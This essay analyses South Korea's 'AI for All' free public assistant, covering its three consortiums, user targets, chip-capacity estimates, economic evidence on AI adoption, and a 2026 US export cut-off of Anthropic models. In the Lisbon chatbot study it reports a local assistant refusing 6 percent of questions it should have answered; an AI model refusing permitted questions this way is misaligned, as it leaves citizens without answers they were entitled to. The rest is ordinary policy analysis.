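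Kakao has the best route to users. Its messenger, KakaoTalk, has about 49 million of them, nearly the whole country, and they already use it to chat. They will be able to open the assistant from their friends tab or chat list and talk to a character called Boksimi. Kakao plans to let them search, apply for public services, book and pay inside the chat, and to open a marketplace for other developers' agents. But Kakao also added ChatGPT to KakaoTalk in 2025. If it keeps both, the national assistant will have to compete with the market leader inside the same app.

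Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, considered applying but decided to concentrate on its existing AI business, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). It reportedly thought the tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models would leave too little return on its investment. It already has its own model, HyperCLOVA X, and offers free AI services on its own platforms. It also had reason to avoid another public contest, because in January the ministry had eliminated it from the foundation-model project over questions about the independence of HyperCLOVA X's data, and investors had begun to doubt its AI business.

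Naver's decision deprives the project of a company that built its audience over two decades by doing things for Korean users that Google did badly. AI for All has to compete with ChatGPT in the same way. The state is now subsidising Naver's competitors, and Koreans who want a domestic assistant will also be able to use Naver's, which has no quota to meet.

### Five, ten or fifteen million users

Korean reports give three different targets for different things. In late August, *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* (박, 2026) gave a goal of at least 10 million monthly users for the whole project. A week later, each consortium promised about 5 million by the end of the year, and Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year with Goal of 15 Million Users* (2026) added these together to get 15 million. Two of the individual services also have their own targets of 10 million, Kakao's for February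 2027 and SK Telecom's for October 2027.

The 15 million figure adds up the users of three services, and many people will try more than one out of curiosity. If users try 1.5 services on average, 15 million users would be 10 million people, and the August goal and the September headline would describe the same result.

SK Telecom has 17 days, from the launch on 15 December to the deadline on 31 December, in which it hopes to attract almost five times as many people as used A. in all of October. Kakao's targets are much easier. It will reach 5 million if one in ten KakaoTalk users taps on Boksimi once before the new year, and 10 million if one in five does so by February. It could therefore meet both targets without changing which assistant anyone relies on.

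### Whether the chips are enough

A free service with no usage cap needs enough computing power for its busiest hour. The following estimate is based on assumptions that don't come from the ministry or the companies. The assumptions are that the three services together have 5 million monthly users, that 30 percent of them are active on a given day, and that each active user sends five messages and receives an 800-token reply to each.

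1. The daily audience is 5 million × 0.3 = 1.5 million people.
2. They send 1.5 million × 5 = 7.5 million messages.
3. The answers come to 7.5 million × 800 = 6 billion tokens a day.
4. Spread evenly over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 69,400 tokens a second.
5. If the peak is three times the average, the service must produce about 208,000 tokens a second.

The peak is about 407 tokens a second per chip across 512 chips. It would triple at the companies' combined target of 15 million.

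| Monthly users, all three services | Tokens a second at peak | Per chip with 512 chips (2026) | Per chip with 2,000 chips (2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 208,000 | 407 | 104 |
| 15 million | 625,000 | 1,221 | 313 |

For comparison, Nvidia reported in 2025 that a server with eight B200 chips could produce 72,000 tokens a second with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, or 9,000 per chip. That is a manufacturer's best case, from a setting that maximises total output but makes each user wait longer. Maverick is also smaller than A.X K2, with about 400 billion parameters against 688 billion. Even if the Korean services reached only a quarter of the speed Nvidia reported, 512 chips could handle 15 million monthly users who ask ordinary questions.

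The estimate depends most on how many tokens the model generates per message. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and an agent that fills in a form may call the model many times. With five times as many tokens per message, 15 million users would need about 6,100 tokens a second from each of the 512 chips, which is two-thirds of Nvidia's best case and probably out of reach. With 2,000 chips, each would need to generate about 1,560 tokens a second, which looks feasible. The launch version can therefore be a free chatbot for everybody, but the agents that are supposed to set it apart will have to wait for the 2027 chips or run on the companies' own chips.

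Unequal shares could also leave a popular service short of chips. In July the ministry proposed 256 chips for the top-ranked bidder and 128 for each of the other two. A consortium that reached 5 million users with 128 chips would need about 1,630 tokens a second from each chip, four times the first estimate. Some of the companies are adding their own chips. The ministry's director in charge of AI policy expects to see by about March 2027 which services people use most, and the ministry would then give those services more chips.

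The same official said 2,000 B200s are comfortably more than domestic chatbot services need at present. That seems right, though those services are small. If all 18.76 million users of the ChatGPT app moved to them, at the same assumed rate of use, they would need about 390 tokens a second from each of the 2,000 chips. Those users probably use chatbots more heavily than the estimate assumes, but hardware would not be the main obstacle for plain conversation.

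### The government's reasons

One reason to give every citizen an assistant is unequal access. Free versions of foreign assistants limit daily use, so people who pay for a better model can pull further ahead of those who don't. An unlimited free service addresses this as long as its model is about as good as the paid ones. Otherwise, poorer users would have unlimited access to a worse assistant.

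Another reason is dependence on foreign suppliers. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jae-heon, said in September that daily life could come to a halt if Koreans lost access to foreign AI, and that foreign companies can raise their prices without warning. President Lee Jae-myung argued on 1 December that a public AI would protect national security and prevent leaks of national data, citing a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). These are good reasons to have a working domestic service with spare capacity, but weaker reasons to need 15 million people to use it every month, since people could switch to it in an emergency if they knew it existed and it had been running long enough to be reliable.

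The most ambitious reason is industrial. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) compares Lee's bet on AI to earlier presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. Korean model makers would get millions of users, records of what goes wrong, and experience running a very large service. In July, *靑 김용범 "모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장"* (최, 2026) reported that the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, described the state's role as organising the market, carrying the early risk, and withdrawing once the market can support itself. South Korea has done this successfully before, but its shipbuilders and carmakers had to sell abroad, where customers could compare them with all their competitors. AI for All faces the same comparison at home, where competing products are also free.

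### What the critics doubt

Quality is the most common worry. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that the models from the foundation-model project were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. The government now sounds much more confident. According to 김 (2026), *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*, Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the ministry had originally aimed to match the free versions of foreign services but had reached more than 90 percent of the performance of the paid ones. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gives the figure as "almost 90 per cent". A day later, The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that Bae promised quality on a par with global companies.

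None of these accounts includes the ministry's method of measurement, so the 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. The remaining gap could go unnoticed if the test questions were easy, or it might mean failing at the tasks people pay for if they were hard. The companies are more modest. A Kakao vice-president said it would be hard to beat American firms on performance for now, and a manager at SK Telecom said the company was following the global leaders and would rather launch quickly and improve later. In the logit model, even a small gap can halve a newcomer's potential share if everybody notices it.

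Launching quickly has its own risks. The ministry conceded in July that the schedule was tight, but noted that the companies were building on existing models. The trial planned for September began on 16 October, and at first only staff of the consortium companies and public bodies could take part, according to 유 (2026), in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. The ministry has also set up a red team, which attacks the service to find weaknesses. But a closed trial can't reproduce the effects of millions of people arriving in the same week. Bae says the finished version may not come until 2027. If the December version disappoints, many people won't come back to try the finished one.

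Critics say that AI for All overlaps with the foundation-model project and spreads chips and money too thinly. The ministry's defenders reply that one project trains models and the other turns them into products. The defenders' argument is stronger, because a model without an application reaches nobody, but the division only works if lessons from running the services reach the people who train the models. Some in the industry would rather the state paid to put Korean models into popular portals and apps, which would be cheaper than building new services. KT and Kakao are doing part of this anyway.

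A harder complaint to answer is that free public services may take customers from private Korean companies that sell AI subscriptions. Nobody has explained how the services will pay for themselves once state support ends. The ministry allows adverts and paid features, but the foreign companies have those too.

Domestic companies raise privacy concerns too. The operators hold users' data and are responsible for any leak. They may use the data to improve their services if users consent or if they first remove identifying details. The service will detect users' locations, KT's version will remember their interests and habits, and SK Telecom plans to offer advice based on health records. Storing the data in South Korea protects it from foreign courts and companies, but not from hackers. In April 2025, SK Telecom discovered that intruders had taken SIM-card data on more than 23 million of its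 subscribers.

Haggard argues that the government can decide to give people access to AI but hasn't yet built the capacity to evaluate how it affects hiring, credit and public services. Without that capacity, high usage would be weak evidence that people were better off.

### Free, paid or paid to use it

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee objected to making the service free, which was its main selling point. He told the cabinet that people treat free things as cheap, that a way must be found to charge without burdening anyone, and that the service must not fail. *李 "무료 반대"…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) describes the ideas under discussion: refunds in local currency, which people can spend only in their own area, and vouchers that citizens could give to whichever company they preferred. Lee also suggested a "data dividend" for people who share records of their use. Bae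 repeated the next day that the services would be free.

Charging people, even with a refund, would add a step that ChatGPT doesn't require and would probably reduce the number who try the service. Vouchers are a better idea because they would reward the company that people chose. A company that received a fixed sum regardless would have little reason to improve, as Lee pointed out. Vouchers would conflict with Bae's promise in September never to encourage competition among the three, but that promise also conflicts a little with the ministry's plan to give more chips to the busiest services.

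Paying people to use the assistant is riskier. A one-time reward for a proper trial might work, as it did for Bing in the American search experiment. But if the reward grew with use, people would send messages for the money. The companies' training data would fill with pointless questions, and nobody could tell from the user figures whether anyone wanted the service.

### The minister's own test

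When development began in September, Bae said the project would fail unless its services offered something clearly different from foreign AI. The most likely difference is access to Korean government services. The ministry plans 46 public AI services with 27 government bodies, including 31 services this year, covering matters such as tax advice, health and electronic certificates. SK Telecom is working on 83 kinds of certificate through the government's online portal and a widely used identity app. Even if ChatGPT learned to explain Korean tax law better than a Korean model, it couldn't issue a resident's certificate without the government's cooperation.

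Much of this will come late. The first version will centre on the general chatbot, and specialised agents, such as one for train bookings, will follow from 2027, according to *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). The chatbot is the part of the domestic services that differs least from ChatGPT and is most likely to be worse. It might have been wiser to launch a smaller product in December that did a few official tasks extremely well, with chat as a secondary feature.

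SK Telecom's phone calls and KT's shopping advice could bring people back more often than official business does, but foreign companies can build their own versions. KakaoTalk probably has the best chance of making the assistant a daily habit, since people would see it whenever they opened their messages.

### What success would look like in 2027

The first useful figures will come in March 2027, when the ministry reviews usage after the launch publicity has faded. If the three services attract 15 million users and keep a third of them, as in the search experiment, they would have about 5 million. That would be a respectable start, though it would look like a collapse next to the year-end headline figure.

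October 2027 is a fairer month to compare with the 2026 figures. The project would meet its original goal if 10 million different people used at least one of the services that month, but the time they spent would better show whether they relied on it. In October 2026, Claude's 2.1 million users spent 3.88 million hours in its app. If 10 million people used AI for All for 25 minutes each in October 2027, they would spend about 4.2 million hours, slightly more than Claude's users did. That much use would make AI for All a useful second assistant and a credible fallback.

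To become many people's main assistant, it would need about 100 minutes from each of those 10 million, or nearly 17 million hours, a third of the time Koreans spent in the ChatGPT app in October 2026. The record of A. and of other countries' assistants gives no reason to think this is likely within a year. A smaller audience could still be a success if it included 2 or 3 million people who had never used an assistant before, because one of the government's stated aims was to narrow the gap between people who use assistants and people who don't. Fewer than 5 million monthly users in October would be a failure unless most of them were first-time users. At that level, the 2027 budget would be more than 50,000 won, or about $35, per person.

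Outsiders may struggle to check any of these numbers. Mobile Index counts phone apps, but Kakao's assistant runs as a web page inside KakaoTalk, and SK Telecom's users may make a phone call instead. The complete figures will have to come from the three companies, which have an incentive to report high numbers because the ministry plans to allocate chips by usage. The ministry could require each company to report daily users, time spent and the share of December's users who are still active, using the same definitions, and could then publish the results.

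## What a country gains from usage, whoever owns the model

AI for All spends public money to move Koreans from foreign assistants to domestic ones. But if a country gains mainly from using AI rather than owning it, South Korea already gets much of the benefit through ChatGPT.

### The argument from earlier technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which have uses in almost every industry and keep improving for decades. Ding argues that a country gains more from putting such a technology to work in factories, farms and offices everywhere than from the profits of dominating the new industry. A common view is instead that the country that invents the technology dominates that industry and grows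 powerful on the profits. Widespread use takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers, so Ding pays more attention to technical colleges than to famous inventors.

The rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century is one of Ding's cases. Germany led in chemicals, the most science-based industry of the time, and Britain had pioneered many of the basic machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American manufacturers were better than those in either country at spreading machine tools from one industry to the next. Gunmakers used them to produce interchangeable parts, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted the same methods. New colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and common standards for screws let parts from different factories fit together. Around the turn of the century, the United States overtook Britain in output per head.

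Japan, by contrast, led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American universities trained far more software engineers, American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never caught up.

Ding's history strongly supports spending on skills and adoption, but it gives less support for relying on foreign suppliers. The United States made most of its own machine tools, and a machine tool keeps working if its maker's government turns hostile. The history also concerns how far a technology spreads through production, which monthly user counts don't measure.

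The Tony Blair Institute makes a similar argument in its policy advice. Song and colleagues expect wide deployment to bring many countries far greater returns than competing to train the most advanced models. They want governments to pool national demand, since suppliers will favour the places that promise the most business. The institute isn't neutral on this point, because Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments, has given or pledged it more than £250 million.

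CSET also concludes that rapid adoption can outweigh sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. But its advice is for American policymakers, whom it reassures that the United States can stay closely tied to its allies' AI through "critical chokepoints" such as chips, cloud services and models. A minister in one of those allied countries could reasonably see that as a reason to want a national model.

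### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, starting from usage data that its software sends back to the company and adjusting for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Nam (2026), *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, for South Korea, the Emirates, Singapore and the world, and from 凤凰网 (2026), *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, for the United States and Japan.

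| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 18.8% |

The United States makes the best-known assistants but ranks 21st in usage. Norway, Ireland and Spain, none of which has a leading model, were all in the top six at the end of 2025. Owning a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for high usage. Income and good internet access seem to matter much more.

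South Korea climbed from 25th to 18th place in the second half of 2025 and reached 12th in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft credits the 2025 rise to government policy, better Korean in the leading models, and a craze for using ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and doesn't mention a Korean model. On the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) partly attributes later growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to better Asian-language abilities.

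The timing fits only some of this explanation. Free ChatGPT users got access to GPT-4o in May 2024 and the Ghibli craze came in April 2025, both before the climb in the rankings. GPT-5 fits better because it arrived in August 2025. The policies Microsoft lists, which include a new national committee, a law and plans for specialised schools, are unlikely to have changed many people's habits within months. Most likely, foreign assistants became good at Korean, and people who had first tried them for fun found more uses for them.

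Microsoft sells AI products and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it benefits when governments treat usage as a measure of national success. It probably isn't inflating its usage totals, because the OECD got a similar result from web traffic. But it seems to undercount domestic services, as it did in China, so South Korea might fall in its ranking if millions of Koreans switched from ChatGPT to AI for All.

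OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure how deeply people use AI by counting the tokens that models use to reason before they answer, a measure it calls "thinking capabilities". Among more than 70 countries, users in the leading ones consumed about three times as many of these tokens as users in the lagging ones. The gap between individuals was larger, with the top 5 percent of users consuming at least seven times as many as the median user.

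The comparison between countries covers only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, so it leaves out most users, who pay nothing. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam came out on top. OpenAI acknowledges that a likely reason is that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there are probably unusually keen. The measure also records how much work the model did, not what the user achieved. A student who sets it puzzles for fun can use as many tokens as an engineer. OpenAI presents the gap as a problem that governments can solve by working with OpenAI.

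### From usage to output

A country's output rises when people use AI to do paid work better, or to do it faster and put the saved time to good use. Studies of single workplaces have found large gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant built on an OpenAI model. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and beginners improved most. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines for an American software company. They became more productive without a Filipino model, but the Philippines may not have kept most of the gain, because the American company got cheaper support.

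Across whole workforces, the gains are much smaller. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that American workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working hours. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was 1.4 percent. These figures depend on workers' own estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, which people are not very good at judging.

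The Danish evidence is better because it doesn't rely only on what people remember. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links a survey of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect, including accounting, teaching and programming. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but there was no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. The workers may have produced more without being paid for it, which these records can't show. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, far more people used them and the benefits were 10 to 40 percent larger.

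Firms reported similar results in early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. However, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European and American firms and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent in the European Union. Their definition of AI also covers the analysis of large datasets. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and firms that also spent on training and software gained more.

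Nobody can yet show that the countries with the most AI users have grown faster because of that use. In late 2025 the share of people using AI was 44 percent in France and 28 percent in the United States, but output per hour has grown faster in the United States since ChatGPT appeared. South Korea's economy grew only about 1 percent in 2025, when its usage was rising faster than any other country's. Many other things affect growth, such as a slump in Korean construction, and earlier technologies took decades to show up in national statistics. Most of these studies also cover a period before AI agents could finish long tasks alone, so they may understate what firms can gain now.

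A popular chatbot can be valuable to a country while adding little to its measured output, because much of the use is private. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer accounts by OpenAI and academic economists, found that 73 percent of messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024. Gross domestic product leaves out almost all of that value because most people pay nothing for generative AI.

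A rough calculation for South Korea shows how much the gain from AI depends on its use at work. The share of Koreans using AI rose by about 15 percentage points in a year. If half of this rise was at work, another 7.5 percent of workers used AI. If each saved 3 percent of their time, as in Denmark, the total saving would be 0.225 percent of all working hours. If all of that time became extra output, it would be worth about 6 trillion won a year, and if only a tenth did, about 0.6 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 250 billion won the government plans to spend on AI for All in 2027. But to produce gains of this size, AI for All would itself have to cause a similar rise in use at work. A service aimed at households could reach its target for monthly users and add almost nothing to output.

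### Raising usage without a national model

If the economic gain comes mainly from firms, a government might do best to pay firms to adopt AI. South Korea has done this since 2020. Under its AI voucher scheme, a small or medium-sized company picks a product, such as software that spots defective parts, from a registered supplier, and the state pays most of the bill. In the early years a voucher was worth up to 300 million won, or more than $200,000. The suppliers are mostly Korean, so the scheme supports domestic software companies without requiring a national language model.

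Firms don't always use the vouchers they are offered. In January 2022 the British government offered smaller firms up to £5,000 towards approved business software, hoping to reach 100,000 of them. It closed the scheme about a year later, after fewer than 2,000 had used it. Many small firms had no time to choose a product or change how they worked. The European results suggest that a voucher should also cover training, because mostly larger firms gain from AI without help.

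Governments can also buy foreign assistants in bulk. Estonia began giving them to upper secondary schools in September 2025, starting with about 20,000 pupils and their teachers. OpenAI says that its education version, ChatGPT Edu, is now in every Estonian secondary school and that more than 60 percent of teachers use it weekly. By January 2026 the company had signed education partnerships with Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's association of university rectors.

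Other governments have offered or considered buying AI subscriptions for adults. Singapore has promised six months of premium AI tools to citizens who take selected AI courses, and Malta has offered a year's subscription to people who complete one. Linking the subscription to a course is sensible, since many people with a paid assistant use few of its features. OpenAI found that 19 percent of active users on its business plan had never tried data analysis. Buying for everyone is expensive. In 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed giving the whole country ChatGPT Plus, which The Guardian said could cost up to £2 billion.

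High usage in schools isn't evidence that pupils learn more. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems in mathematics than pupils without AI, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a tutor based on the same model, with instructions drawn up with teachers to give hints and withhold answers. They did 127 percent better in practice than pupils without AI and about as well in the exam. These instructions removed the harm without changing the model's weights, so a ministry that buys a foreign model can still have a lot of influence over what it does in a classroom.

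A public service can also run its own small assistant. Portugal's government website, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025. A large technology company supplies it, and it answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues built an alternative at the University of Lisbon, described in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). It uses Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 further trained on Portuguese text, and runs on the university's own machines. Both chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant pages on the government's site and gives them to the model along with the question.

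The researchers wrote 146 questions, of which 125 had an answer on the website and 21 fell outside the service's scope, such as how to claim back the cost of a Tarot reading. They also made a longer version of each question with personal background, as a citizen might ask it. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each reply with the correct answer and scored the match from 0 to 5.

| System | Short questions | Longer questions |
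|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with government pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Existing gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with government pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system roughly matched the commercial one. The results don't show that it won, because the differences are small and the judge, which is the model from which the researchers built Gervásio, may favour answers worded like its own. The local system also refused 6 percent of the questions it should have answered. On a separate test of 61 requests that a public chatbot should decline, such as one for a dirty joke, it declined 98 percent and the commercial assistant declined all of them.

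Training on Portuguese raised the score for short questions by 0.24 points, and access to the government's web pages raised it by another 0.61. A public-service chatbot may therefore benefit more from a well-kept government website than from a national language model.

"Affordable" is harder to judge, because Branco and colleagues give no budget. In their speed tests, with ten Nvidia L40 chips and 100 people using the system at once, half of them waited 23 seconds or more for 100 tokens, about a short paragraph. With 500 people, half waited a minute or more. A ministry would need many more chips to serve a whole country at busy times, but still far fewer than AI for All, because people ask about passports much less often than they chat.

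### What leaves the country, and what stays

Relying on foreign assistants sends profits abroad, but the sums consumers pay are still small. If one in ten Korean users of the ChatGPT app paid $20 a month, they would send about $450 million a year to OpenAI, or 0.025 percent of the Korean economy. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared their estimate of $97 billion in consumer benefit in the United States with about $7 billion in revenue from American users. Most of the value went to the users, and that should be true of Korean or French users too.

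Payments for AI will grow as firms hand more work to AI agents, and a supplier without rivals could raise its prices until it took most of the gain. At present, suppliers compete hard, and open-weight models limit prices because a domestic firm can run one itself. A country that uses AI depends on somebody continuing to publish good open-weight models, but it doesn't have to publish them.

When people use a foreign assistant, data and experience also go abroad. OpenAI can see that users in Singapore send more than three times as many messages about coding as those in a typical country, while the Korean government had to rely on a survey to estimate how many of its citizens used AI. Governments can limit this loss by making suppliers report statistics and forbidding them to train on pupils' or officials' conversations. They can't easily give a domestic company what a foreign one has learned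 from its users' failed requests. However, the knowledge of how to reorganise a hospital or a factory around AI builds up among the people who work there, and Ding's history suggests that this knowledge is worth more.

Domestic developers may lose their market before they have a chance to improve. A bulk purchase of ChatGPT for schools makes this worse, because it uses public money to give a foreign company the customers a local one most needs. Local firms can build products on foreign models, as many already do, but this only helps companies with narrower products, such as software for dentists, and the model's owner can launch a competing product later. It doesn't help a company that wants to make a general assistant. A government that thinks the country needs a general assistant company of its own has good reason to accept lower usage for a while, but it should be able to say when that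 company will be ready to compete.

The most serious objection is that early dependence narrows later choices. Although they favour adoption, Song and colleagues warn that governments can lock themselves into systems that are too costly to change, and that suppliers now sell local data centres and legal assurances that look like control but deepen dependence. As an example of a deal with conditions, they cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted export controls and limits on working with China in return for access to advanced American computing. The Emirates leads the world in usage, but it gave up some freedom to choose its partners.

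Song and colleagues recommend systems whose parts a government can replace separately. In practice, a ministry would keep its documents, instructions and records on its own machines and connect to the model through a standard interface, so that it could change models without rebuilding the service. It would also need a way to check whether a replacement was good enough, and the Lisbon researchers' questions and answers are a small example of one. With a similar set for each public service, a ministry could test any new model, foreign or domestic, before its contract with the old supplier ran out.

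## What happens when a foreign supplier cuts off access

Relying on foreign AI makes sense only if it stays available. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off worldwide access to an American model within hours.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The government cited a security weakness in the model's safeguards as the reason.

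The US export-control order left Americans free to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including customers who reached them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

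Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did its competitors' models. But two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It kept its older models on sale and released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July.

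On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

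It is unclear which rule foreign customers should now plan around. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official says companies need no permission to release a model and cites a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after that order, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5.

The cut-off might have lasted longer if Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners and block only them. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, several news outlets attributed the reversal partly to criticism from industry, though the government didn't give that explanation. American customers had also lost access, and they have more influence in Washington than foreign ones. When the government relaxed the rules for Mythos 5, it started with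 American organisations.

### How other countries reacted

Politicians abroad were alarmed mainly by the power that Washington had shown, which many called a "kill switch". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, the former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both remarks. The UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026).

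The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on AI, places the episode in a longer series of cut-offs in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has had no access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

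South Korea concluded that it should build more. Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). In addition to its existing foundation-model project, the government plans a programme to build a frontier model, starting in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Japan, by contrast, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another.

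Chinese companies saw an opportunity. Knowledge Atlas, which makes the open-weight GLM models, released a new version and told customers that nobody should be able to take frontier AI away from them. Its shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

### How much users lost

The episode disproves the strongest version of the claim that usage is enough, because a country with high usage and good contracts can still lose access to a model overnight over a dispute it has no part in.

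Most users probably lost very little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations can have come to depend on it. Tom's Hardware reported that the shutdown stopped government and private projects worldwide, which seems exaggerated for a model that new. Cyber defenders with access to Mythos 5 had fewer substitutes. According to Gordon, institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme.

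The best evidence on ordinary users comes from programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment, because users lost Fable 5 whether they wanted to or not. It tracks how often software projects accepted changes proposed by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before, during and after the suspension. It found that higher-scoring models did not get more work done by this measure. Many of those who lost Fable 5 moved to Opus 4.8, which was about as easy as a switch can be because they kept the same tool and supplier. The result may not hold when a company loses a model it has built its work around for a year.

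Switching to another company's model takes more preparation. Greenberg Traurig advises firms to check first whether the substitute meets their promises to customers, their rules on data and any regulations in their industry. Firms also need to know which of their programs call the suspended model. Some firms may not know, because their software adopts the newest model automatically.

If the June order had covered every American supplier, most people would have had to move to a Chinese assistant, a European one such as Mistral's, or whatever their own country had, since nearly everyone uses American assistants. The order therefore gives some idea of how a cut-off might happen, but almost none of how much harm a general one would do.

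### What a cut-off costs

A simple formula helps to separate the issues:

yearly cost of cut-offs = chance per year × length in days × daily value of use × share of that value the fallback cannot replace

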